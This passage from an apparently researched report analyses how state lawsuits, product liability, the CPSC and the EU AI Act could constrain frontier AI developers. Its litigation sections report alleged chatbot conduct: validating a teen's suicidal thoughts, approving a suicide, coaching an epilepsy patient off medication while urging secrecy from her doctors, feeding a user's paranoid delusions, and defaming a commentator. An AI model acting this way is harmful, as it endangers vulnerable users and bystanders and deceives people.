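Supporters of the original demand could reply that these terms let OpenAI continue before it knows how to control the result, and that being unable to show a self-improving model is safe is the best reason to stop. This is a serious argument, and it would be a good one to put to a legislature. But a state suing under a consumer law normally has to prove that the company did something wrong. The original demand would make OpenAI prove that its future work is safe, and nothing in an ordinary deception statute clearly allows a judge to require that.

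#### Would it cover models that OpenAI never sells?

The demand would cover at least some internal deployment, because both reports describe a restriction on development. OpenAI could not avoid it by keeping a self-improving model inside the company, but it could still use a powerful model internally for other work, such as searching for flaws in software, as long as the model was not improving itself or building a successor.

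OpenAI would probably argue that a judge in Iowa or Kansas has no authority to supervise research in San Francisco. Those states can more easily justify an order about chatbots that their own residents use. California has a stronger case for supervising that research, since OpenAI has its headquarters there and the state's lawsuit already concerns testing.

An order would also bind only OpenAI, so its competitors could continue. On 12 November, four non-profits, including Public Citizen, tried to avoid this problem by suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business together. They sued under the same unfair competition law as California and asked a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the non-profits list recursive self-improvement among five practices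 they consider unlawful. But the law requires private plaintiffs, unlike California's attorney general, to have lost money or property.

### What the states add to the FTC, and what they lack

Unlike the FTC, states can often seek penalties for a first violation. They can also claim damages and sue for public nuisance, which has no equivalent in Section 5. Ayres and Braithwaite's argument about regulatory capture also suggests that OpenAI cannot end all of the cases by winning over one agency.

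Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states. Election makes these attorneys general more independent of the White House than the FTC's commissioners are, but it also influences which cases they bring. Voters, especially parents, are far more likely to ask what their attorney general did about a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide than about a model that OpenAI has not built. The eight states filed about three weeks before the November elections, which may help explain why children dominated the announcements, though it doesn't weaken the states' evidence.

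Party politics seems to matter less here than in many other technology disputes. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued on 14 October are Republicans, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Arizona's, California's and Oregon's are Democrats. The coalition is still much smaller than the group of 42 attorneys general who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta.

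The states' biggest weakness is a lack of technical staff. Attorneys general's offices know how to investigate false advertising, but few have people who can read an agent's logs or judge an alignment test. States often hire outside law firms for large cases. Kentucky brought a chatbot lawsuit with a firm that had played a leading role in the opioid and social media litigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. These firms have the money and experience to fight a large company, but they often work for a share of what the state wins. That gives them little reason to pursue a demand about self-improving models that would bring in no money.

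The lawsuits could also produce conflicting orders. One judge might require age checks for every user, while another might reject them because they would force adults to hand over identity documents. OpenAI says it wants policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". That position is partly self-serving, but it is also a fair criticism of making rules through separate lawsuits against one developer. If OpenAI adopted the strictest order everywhere, one state could set the standard for the whole country, unless federal officials succeed in overriding state law.

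### Where the cases stand

No court appears to have ruled on any of the state lawsuits by early December, and none of them appears to have been settled or moved to federal court. Moving them would be difficult because a state suing in its own name does not count as a citizen, so federal courts could not hear the cases as disputes between citizens of different states.

In May 2026 an Iowa judge refused to dismiss the core of the state's consumer-fraud lawsuit against the gaming platform Roblox (Iowa Attorney General's *Newsroom*). OpenAI may therefore struggle to get the allegations about children dismissed early in Iowa. The ruling doesn't indicate how a court would treat claims about self-improving models.

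A settlement may be more likely than a trial on every claim. In August 2026, Meta settled claims by nearly every state over harm to children, for $18 billion according to Levy or $17.1 billion according to the Kansas Attorney General's *News Releases*. Meta also agreed to stronger protections for young users and soon urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. In a settlement, OpenAI could agree to limits on self-improving models that a judge would be unlikely to impose. But the attorneys general would negotiate mainly over money and children's safety, and could drop the demand about self-improvement to get more of both.

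## Can a frontier model be a defective product?

Injured people and bereaved families can sue without waiting for the FTC or a state to act. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted five new private complaints against OpenAI in the week that eight states sued it. Many private plaintiffs rely on product liability, which requires them to show that a chatbot is a product, that it had a defect, and that the defect caused the injury. As of early December 2026, no jury appears to have decided such a case.

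### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, applies to products and generally not to services. A patient injured by a surgeon's mistake must prove that the surgeon was careless, but a patient whose pacemaker had a manufacturing defect need only prove the defect. Courts have typically treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

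Courts have also been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product. It said aviation charts, which other courts had treated as products, were different because a pilot uses a chart much like a compass.

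*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the leading case on chatbots. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of her claims proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about faults in the app itself, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). A missing age check would be a defect in the app, but something a character said might count as expression.

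Lawyers disagree about how much the judge in Garcia's case decided. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says she determined that the chatbot was a product for these claims, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, says the question remained open. She was ruling on Garcia's allegations before either side had presented evidence. The case settled before she reached the merits, and other courts can disagree with her.

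In lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a dynamic online service and not a static, tangible product, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). That argument has some force when ChatGPT explains which mushrooms are poisonous, because it is then acting much like a book. It has much less when an agent deletes someone's files, because that is more like a machine malfunctioning, and nobody has read anything or acted on an idea.

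Plaintiffs who lose this argument can still sue for negligence, which covers services too. But they then have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

### What is a defect when the answers vary?

Two people can ask ChatGPT the same question and get different answers, one of which may be dangerous. Because both people used the same model, the dangerous answer is not a manufacturing defect in the usual sense, so most plaintiffs argue that the design is defective. Matt and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam killed himself in 2025, say ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" when it validated his self-destructive thoughts, according to Courthouse News.

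To decide whether a model's design is defective, a court would have to consider how a different design would perform across many conversations. One dangerous answer doesn't prove a defect, just as one crash doesn't prove that a car is badly designed. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. Suppose each has one conversation, and the model gives dangerous advice in one out of 100,000. A filter that removed 90% of those answers would prevent 2,700 of them a week. If it also blocked 2% of harmless conversations, 6 million people would lose an answer that might have helped them. The court would also need to know how serious both kinds of harm were.

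Families suing OpenAI say it already has a better design, which it uses to protect copyright. The Raines allege that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026, make a similar argument. They allege that ChatGPT planned how she could stop taking her seizure medicine over about 25 days and urged her not to tell her doctors. OpenAI's published rules for its models don't let users override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but give less authority to the guidance against regulated medical advice, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

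The comparison shows that OpenAI can make some rules firm, but not that a firm rule would work as well for medicine, since dangerous advice is probably harder to recognise than a copyrighted passage. A ban on all medical advice would also deprive users of a lot of useful advice. The Wans would have a better case if they proposed a narrower rule, such as refusing to write schedules for stopping epilepsy drugs.

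Some courts instead ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and the Raines also use this test. Most people would expect a chatbot not to encourage a teenager's suicide. But California's supreme court held in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that the test suits only dangers jurors can judge from everyday experience. Few jurors know how well a coding model should resist a hacker, so that kind of case would need experts and the comparison with an alternative design.

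### Who or what caused the harm?

Plaintiffs must also show that the defect contributed to the injury. OpenAI denies this in *Raine*. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the company as attributing any harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT.

Misuse doesn't usually excuse a maker that could have foreseen it. Carmakers, for example, must design for crashes even though drivers are not supposed to crash. OpenAI will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen distressed teenagers using its chatbot. Its better argument is that other things in a person's life led to the death, and courts have often treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation.

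Chat transcripts help the families because they show in detail how someone used the product, which lawyers in older product cases could rarely do. On the morning of his death, Zane Shamblin, who was 23, told ChatGPT that it was time, and it replied with approval. His family and three others also allege that OpenAI violated California's ban on deliberately aiding suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The word "deliberately" could be a problem for them, because a company can be careless without meaning to help anyone die.

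Causation would be harder to prove after a biological attack. The attacker might have used textbooks and several models, and the victims would have to show that one developer's model made a real difference. If the attacker had run a downloadable model on a private computer, the developer would have no transcript of the exchange.

### Does free speech protect the output?

Developers also invoke the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction, including through lawsuits. Character argued that its users had a right to receive what its chatbots wrote. Conway let the company assert its users' rights but was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was protected speech.

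A second defence, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, protects online services from liability for what other people post. According to the National Law Review, it is very unlikely to protect AI companies. ChatGPT composes its own answers, so OpenAI would struggle to describe them as somebody else's content.

Plaintiffs hope to avoid both defences by challenging the product's design. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury verdict worth millions of dollars against Meta and YouTube over harm to a child. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features caused harm regardless of the content, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal.

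Design is harder to separate from content in a chatbot than in a social media app. Instagram's endless feed works the same way whatever people post, but nobody can tell that ChatGPT is too agreeable without reading what it writes. Missing age checks, weak parental controls and failures to end a conversation are easier to describe as design.

Even if chatbot output counts as speech, developers can be liable for some of it. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the commentator Robby Starbuck sue Google over AI answers that falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. He alleges that Google's AI told him it had shown false statements to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he can't rely on that figure while calling the AI unreliable (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026)). The judge accepted the allegation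 for now because Delaware requires only that a claim be conceivable at this stage.

### Injured people who never used the chatbot

Product liability extends beyond buyers. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a car allegedly lost its drive shaft and hit another vehicle. California's supreme court let the people in the other vehicle sue under strict liability, reasoning that bystanders need at least as much protection as buyers because they have no chance to inspect the product.

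Several lawsuits against OpenAI follow this pattern. The heirs of Suzanne Adams, who was 83, say ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions and directed them at her before he killed her and himself (Fortune (2025)). The son's estate is suing separately. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, let that lawsuit continue alongside the Adams case, without deciding whether ChatGPT was defective. He observed that whether the model encouraged harm to others was not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged self-harm, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. A developer could therefore have adequate safeguards against suicide but inadequate ones against violence toward others.

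| Cases | People hurt | Latest step found |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | A user aged 14 | Most claims survived in May 2025, then the parties settled |
| *Raine* and related cases in San Francisco | Mostly users, five of whom died in the first eight cases | A judge approved the plaintiffs' legal team in August 2026 |
| The son of Suzanne Adams | A user, who also killed his mother | The case can continue alongside the Adams family's |
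| Florida State University shooting | Bystanders | OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended claims in November |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | Bystanders | A hearing on moving the cases to Canada is due on 17 December |

*Raine* has not yet produced the ruling that many lawyers are waiting for. A San Francisco court coordinated it with 11 other cases in February, and MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the judge approved the leadership team in August. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that on 1 December the families still did not know whether they could hold OpenAI legally responsible.

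Bystanders hurt by a criminal face an extra difficulty. In the Florida cases, OpenAI says it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). This defence is strong if ChatGPT told the gunman only what a library book would have, but weaker against the allegation that ChatGPT told him an attack would draw more attention if children were among the victims.

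The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs rely more on what OpenAI knew. The attacker killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had closed the attacker's first account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. The plaintiffs say two employees saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, but OpenAI decided the case did not meet its threshold. One plaintiff compares OpenAI to a psychotherapist, who in California may have to protect someone a patient threatens. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist and that none of the more than 10,000 messages on the account mentioned the school. If the plaintiffs are right about the two employees, the fault lay in a decision by OpenAI's staff, which is easier to challenge as negligence than as a defect in ChatGPT.

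A bystander can occasionally get a court order before anyone is injured. In April 2026 a woman who said her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her won a temporary order requiring OpenAI, which had already suspended his account, to keep it locked (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)).

Bystanders who lose only money have much weaker claims. After a gas leak near Los Angeles, California's supreme court held in 2019 that local businesses could not sue in negligence for income they lost when residents moved away. If a model helped criminals shut down a payment network, thousands of shops could lose a day's sales and have no claim. Most product liability claims also require the maker to have put the product into circulation. The July attack took place during OpenAI's own testing, so Hugging Face would have more success suing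 OpenAI for negligence than for product liability.

### Europe's new directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, settles some of these questions for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product, and its preamble says that this includes AI systems and software that people use through the cloud. Free, open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

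The preamble also says that information is not a product. An Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. In 2021, the EU's highest court held under the old directive that the newspaper was not a defective product. OpenAI could compare a chatbot's medical advice to the newspaper's. A person injured by the advice could reply that the software that produced it was defective. The court has not yet ruled on this question.

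Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Judges must consider, among other things:

- how people can reasonably be expected to use the product
- the effect of its ability to learn or acquire new features after release
- the cybersecurity rules that apply to it
- the needs of the people it is for

A developer that keeps control of its model through updates can be liable for a defect that arises after release, though a product does not become defective just because a better one is on the market. Under the preamble, a model that is substantially modified by an update counts as newly placed on the market, so some models released before the deadline may come under the new rules.

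#### Evidence and presumptions

Injured people must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Suppose a father in Spain says a chatbot persuaded his daughter to stop taking her medicine. Once he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant test results, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court must presume the chatbot was defective.

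The court must also presume a defect if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. Once the father proves a defect, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of such a defect.

Even with the documents, he may find the model too complex to explain. If this makes proof excessively difficult, he only has to show that a defect or the causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by showing that the daughter had stopped taking her medicine before she used the chatbot. Judges will have to decide what "excessively difficult" means, and a generous interpretation could cover most claims about frontier models.

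#### What the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or to data that people don't use professionally. It excludes purely financial losses, and neither discrimination nor an invasion of privacy counts on its own. Only individuals can claim, not companies.

If an agent erased the files on a photographer's computer, she could claim compensation under the directive for her family pictures but not for those she had taken for clients. Hugging Face could not claim under the directive, though it might have a claim under national negligence law.

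A developer also escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the developer's control. This defence could matter a great deal for frontier models, which often behave in ways that surprise their makers. It depends on what the most advanced researchers could have discovered, not on what the developer knew, so it would fail if outside researchers had already published a way of detecting the defect. EU countries may remove the defence in some circumstances.

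### The AI LEAD Act

US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue developers over defective designs, missing warnings and broken express promises. It would also stop developers from using contracts to waive people's rights.

| | EU directive | AI LEAD Act |
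|---|---|---|
| Is an AI system a product? | Yes, as software | Yes |
| Main test for a bad design | The safety people are entitled to expect | A reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the harm |
| Help with evidence | Disclosure orders and presumptions | Mostly the usual American exchange of evidence before trial |
| Who can sue | Injured people | Injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general |
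| Status | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Neither chamber appears to have passed it |

If Congress does not act before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and the senators will have to reintroduce it. The bill would settle whether ChatGPT is a product, but families would still have to prove causation, and a federal statute cannot override a First Amendment defence.

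### What if the developer cannot pay?

Many American courts test for design defects by comparing the cost of a safeguard with the harm it would prevent. Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $40 million a year and reduce the yearly chance of a $20 billion accident from 1% to 0.4%. It would prevent $120 million a year in expected harm (0.006 × $20 billion). Unless the safeguard also makes the model much less useful, leaving it out is a design defect.

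Now suppose the developer has only $5 billion. It cannot lose more than that in a judgment, so the safeguard reduces its expected liability by only $30 million (0.006 × $5 billion). The safeguard costs $40 million, so the developer expects to save money by leaving it out. The design is legally defective, but liability gives the developer no financial reason to fix it. The safeguard would pay for itself only if the developer had at least about $6.7 billion to lose.

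These calculations depend on probabilities that nobody can measure well. If the safeguard cut the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, it would prevent $20 million in expected harm, so a court should not call its absence a defect. The jury would also decide after the accident, when a 1% chance might look much larger.

Some AI companies already have trouble paying. Character.AI, which faced several lawsuits over the deaths of minors, is bankrupt (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Judge Conway had kept Google and Character's founders in the *Garcia* case, and a plaintiff can sometimes recover from a richer defendant such as Google. The largest developers could probably pay for a $20 billion accident. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that Anthropic's planned stock market listing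 could value it at about $1.4 trillion. But a company's value isn't cash, and much of it could disappear after a disaster. Even the largest developers would have trouble paying for a larger accident.

#### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to make developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes adding punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller injury in a way that could easily have been much worse. Punitive damages usually require malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement. He would also hold developers strictly liable for some especially dangerous systems.

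In the earlier example, the $20 billion accident would leave victims with $15 billion in uncompensated losses. At a 1% chance a year, that is an expected loss of $150 million a year that the developer can ignore. Suppose the same flaw also has a 10% chance each year of causing a near miss that costs someone $10 million. If a court added $1.5 billion in punitive damages to each near miss, the developer would pay the missing $150 million a year on average. A safeguard that cut the chance of a near miss to 4% would then save the developer $90 million a year in expected punitive damages. Added to the $30 million from before, that makes the safeguard worth $120 million a year to the developer, the same as its value to everyone else. The developer also has enough money to pay the $1.5 billion.

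The US Constitution is a serious obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be lawful, and a $1.5 billion award on top of $10 million in compensation is 150 times. With a limit of nine times, the safeguard would save the developer only about $36 million a year in total, still less than it costs. The court also ruled in 2007 that a jury may not punish a company for injuries to people outside the lawsuit. Weil's supporters can point to a 1993 case in which the court upheld a punitive award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the scheme could have cost the victim far more. But that victim was a party to the lawsuit, while an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people outside it.

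Juries would also have to estimate how close a small accident came to becoming a disaster, and they could be badly wrong. A developer facing $1.5 billion for a near miss would have a strong reason to hide it. The proposal does nothing if the first serious accident is also the catastrophe.

#### Compulsory insurance

Another option, which Weil also supports, is to require developers to carry insurance. A fair premium for a policy covering the full $20 billion would be about $200 million a year without the safeguard and $80 million with it. The developer would save $120 million on premiums by spending $40 million on the safeguard.

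This works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard is effective. Insurers have decades of data on car crashes but none on AI catastrophes, so they might charge every developer roughly the same or refuse to cover the risk. If they refused, the insurance requirement would amount to a ban. Some people would welcome that because they think nobody should sell a model too dangerous to insure. Others would object that it would let insurers make a decision that belongs to elected governments, and that only the richest developers could afford to stay in business.

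The nuclear industry offers a partial model. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 US law, reactor owners buy private insurance and must all contribute to a shared fund if the damage from an accident exceeds that coverage. The insurance and the fund together provide more than $16 billion. A shared fund would give AI developers a reason to watch one another's safety. But the Act also limits what the nuclear industry has to pay and leaves Congress to decide what to do about larger losses.

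The required insurance can influence the developer even if it doesn't cover the worst possible loss. In the example, a $2 billion policy on top of the developer's own $5 billion would make the safeguard worth about $42 million a year, slightly more than it costs. But if the accident happened anyway, $13 billion of the victims' losses would still be uncompensated.

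## Could a product-safety regulator keep a frontier model off the market?

Lawsuits and insurance can make a dangerous model expensive to sell, but a product-safety regulator can forbid the sale. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) forbids the sale of unsafe cots and lawnmowers, but it probably has no power over a chatbot that isn't part of a physical product. The European Commission has been able to take a frontier model off the EU market since August 2026. It has not yet done so, and developers don't need its approval to release a model.

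### Is a chatbot a consumer product?

The U.S. *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972) defines a consumer product as an "article", or a component of one, that companies make or sell for people to use at home, at school, in recreation "or otherwise". It excludes cars, medicines, aircraft, food and some other goods that have their own regulators. The Congressional Research Service explains in *The Consumer Product Safety Act* that this definition largely determines what the CPSC can regulate.

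ChatGPT fits most of the definition because OpenAI sells it to ordinary people for personal use. But the definition uses the word "article", which suggests a physical object. No court appears to have decided whether the word covers software that runs on a company's servers.

The CPSC claims authority over AI inside physical goods. At a forum in March 2021, it said it had the last word on the safety of household products that use AI, according to Foley & Lardner's *The CPSC Digs In on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). A CPSC staff report, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products*, proposed a way to assess such products, but the commissioners had neither reviewed nor accepted it when the agency released it. The CPSC's AI strategy is about using AI to spot hazards.

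The agency could regulate a teddy bear that talks through a chatbot, because the bear is clearly an article and the chatbot might be a component of it. But recalling the bear would leave the same model on sale everywhere else.

The definition also excludes articles that companies do not customarily sell to consumers. If a developer decided that a model was too good at hacking for the public and sold it only to security firms, that might be a sensible precaution, but it would also put the model outside the CPSC's authority.

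The Act covers risks of death, personal injury, and serious or frequent illness. That could include the risk from a chatbot that encourages suicide, but not from an agent that empties bank accounts. A model that helps someone make a pathogen would create a risk of death, and the victims wouldn't need to be customers because Congress told the CPSC to protect "the public".

### What the CPSC could do if software counted

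Congress could settle the question by adding software to the definition. The CPSC would then have some powers that the FTC lacks.

A manufacturer must "immediately inform" the CPSC when it has information reasonably supporting the conclusion that its product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The agency's rules generally give the company 24 hours to report, or up to 10 working days if it first needs to investigate. The duty applies even if no accident has happened, so a developer would probably have to report if its own tests showed that a model already on sale gave working instructions for a nerve agent. California's SB 53, by contrast, mostly requires reports after something has gone wrong.

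But the public might not hear about the report. The Act generally stops the CPSC from publishing it unless the company agrees, the agency brings or settles a case, or public safety requires disclosure. Consumer groups would therefore often lack the information that Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism depends on.

Anyone can petition the CPSC for a safety rule, and the agency must grant or deny the petition within a reasonable time and give its reasons. CAIDP had no right to an answer when it complained to the FTC about GPT-4. A consumer organisation can also challenge a finished CPSC rule in a federal appeals court.

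After a hearing, the CPSC can order a company to stop distributing a hazardous product, warn the public, and offer a repair, replacement or refund. The severity of the risk alone can qualify a defect for such an order. That would help with rare but enormous dangers, because the judges in the *LabMD* case doubted the FTC's reading of its statute as covering such dangers.

In an emergency, the agency can go straight to court. It must show an "imminent and unreasonable" risk of death, serious illness or severe injury, but it does not have to compare costs with benefits. A judge can then order a recall or have the product seized. Imminence would be hard to prove for a model that might help a terrorist at some unknown time.

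Recalls would work unusually well for a model that runs on its developer's servers. OpenAI could change or switch off ChatGPT for everyone within hours, whereas the owner of a faulty cot has to hear about the recall and act on it. With a downloadable model, a regulator has to act before the release, because nobody can get all the copies back once thousands of people have them.

### The agency's money and leadership

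The CPSC is poorly equipped to take on this work. It had a budget of about $151 million in 2024 and requested $135 million for 2026, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls And Recent Enforcement Actions*. The lower request reflected a plan to move the agency's work into the health department, which would need an act of Congress.

Consumer Reports found that the CPSC's full-time staff had fallen from 546 in 2024 to an estimated 459, although the agency oversees about 15,000 product categories (Scripps News' *Consumer Reports sounds alarm over federal product safety watchdog*). The CPSC replied that it had issued more recalls and warnings than ever. That is a reasonable defence of its work on physical goods, but testing whether a model can help make a weapon requires different skills from stopping faulty heaters at a port.

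The agency also spent about a year with a single commissioner. President Trump removed its three Democrats in May 2025 without citing a cause. The two remaining commissioners, both Republicans, voted to give the chairman nearly all of the agency's powers. One of them resigned that August, leaving only Acting Chairman Peter Feldman. A developer that received an order from him in that period would probably have gone to court to challenge his authority to act alone.

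Two new commissioners restored the CPSC's quorum on 8 September 2026 (CPSC, *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze*, 2026). Feldman was still acting chairman in late October, the CPSC reports. His term was due to end that month, but he can stay for up to another year if the Senate does not confirm a successor (Mondaq, *No Quorum No More?*, 2026).

### When is a voluntary standard good enough?

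Even a well-funded and fully staffed CPSC could not always write its own rules for frontier models. The Act requires it to rely on an industry's voluntary standard if following the standard would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk and companies are likely to comply substantially. The standard must be finished, and consumer groups must have a chance to comment before the agency relies on it. The agency must then monitor compliance, and a company must report any product that doesn't meet the standard.

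Replacing an inadequate industry standard can still be difficult. Children continued to strangle in window-blind cords despite the industry's standard, so the CPSC adopted a mandatory rule in 2022. A federal appeals court threw out the rule in 2023, partly because of errors in the agency's comparison of costs and benefits. The Act also requires the agency to choose the least burdensome rule that adequately reduces the risk.

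Developers' safety frameworks would probably fail the CPSC's test. Each company writes its own and can change it, so there is no common standard for measuring compliance. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex suggests that outsiders cannot always tell whether a developer has followed its own framework.

"Substantial compliance" also protects the public less with frontier models than with cots. If nine out of ten equally large cot makers follow a good standard, about nine in ten new cots are safe. But if nine out of ten developers stop their models from helping to make pathogens, an attacker can use the tenth developer's model. A regulator would need almost every capable developer to comply.

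The CPSC's rule still has an advantage over the American approach to frontier AI, because it makes a public body decide whether the industry's standard is adequate and lets it replace one that isn't. SB 53 doesn't let California reject a developer's framework for being too weak.

### The EU AI Act as product-safety law

The EU based much of its 2024 AI Act on its rules for goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The process starts with a system's intended purpose, the use its provider describes in instructions, advertisements and technical documents.

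The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so the provider of a program that sorts job applications has to manage the program's risks, use suitable data, keep records and let a person oversee it. Before selling the program, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, a check that the program meets these requirements. Providers do this themselves for most uses on the list, but AI in some products, such as many medical devices, needs an outside assessor.

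A provider that follows official European standards is presumed to have met the requirements they cover. After the sale, national market surveillance authorities can inspect the program and order the provider to fix, withdraw or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers copies that customers already have. Most of the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

This process suits the recruitment program because a tester knows what to look for. The tester could run 10,000 old applications through the program and compare how often it rejects equally qualified men and women.

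A frontier model might sort job applications, write software and answer medical questions, and its developer cannot test it for every use. The developer could write "not for recruitment" in the instructions, but an employer that ignored them might then become responsible for a model it cannot fix. Some of the worst dangers, such as help with making pathogens, are also unrelated to any purpose for which a model is sold.

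The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models. EU governments and the European Parliament were still working on the text when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and they eventually added a chapter for such models.

### The chapter on systemic risk

Under the Act, developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, tell companies that build on their models what the models can and cannot do, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

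The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, or 10 trillion trillion. A common estimate of this total is six times the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) times the tokens (pieces of text) it trains on. A model with 200 billion parameters that trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations and cross the threshold.

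Developers can estimate the amount of computation before training starts, which makes it useful to a regulator. But it doesn't measure how dangerous the resulting model is. Better methods might produce an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computation. The Commission can therefore classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risks, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not present such risks.

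The additional duties, as listed in Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), are to:

- evaluate the model, including through organised attempts to find weaknesses and ways to misuse it
- assess and reduce its risks
- document serious incidents and report them
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on from cyberattacks

None of these duties depends on an intended purpose. Releasing a model under an open licence does not exempt it from them either.

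A voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts, explains how to comply with the Act. Arab 48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among its signatories. Unlike American law, the Code sets detailed requirements for a safety framework. For example, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a framework must explain who oversees risk, who manages it, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is effective. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

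The Commission can demand documents and, if they are not enough, test the model itself. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion.

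The Commission doesn't have to find an injured customer or prove that software is an "article", but it cannot make developers wait for its approval. If a developer skipped an important test before publishing a downloadable model, the Commission could order a recall and fine the company, but downloaded copies would still be in circulation.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in dealings with the office, dates them to 24 August.

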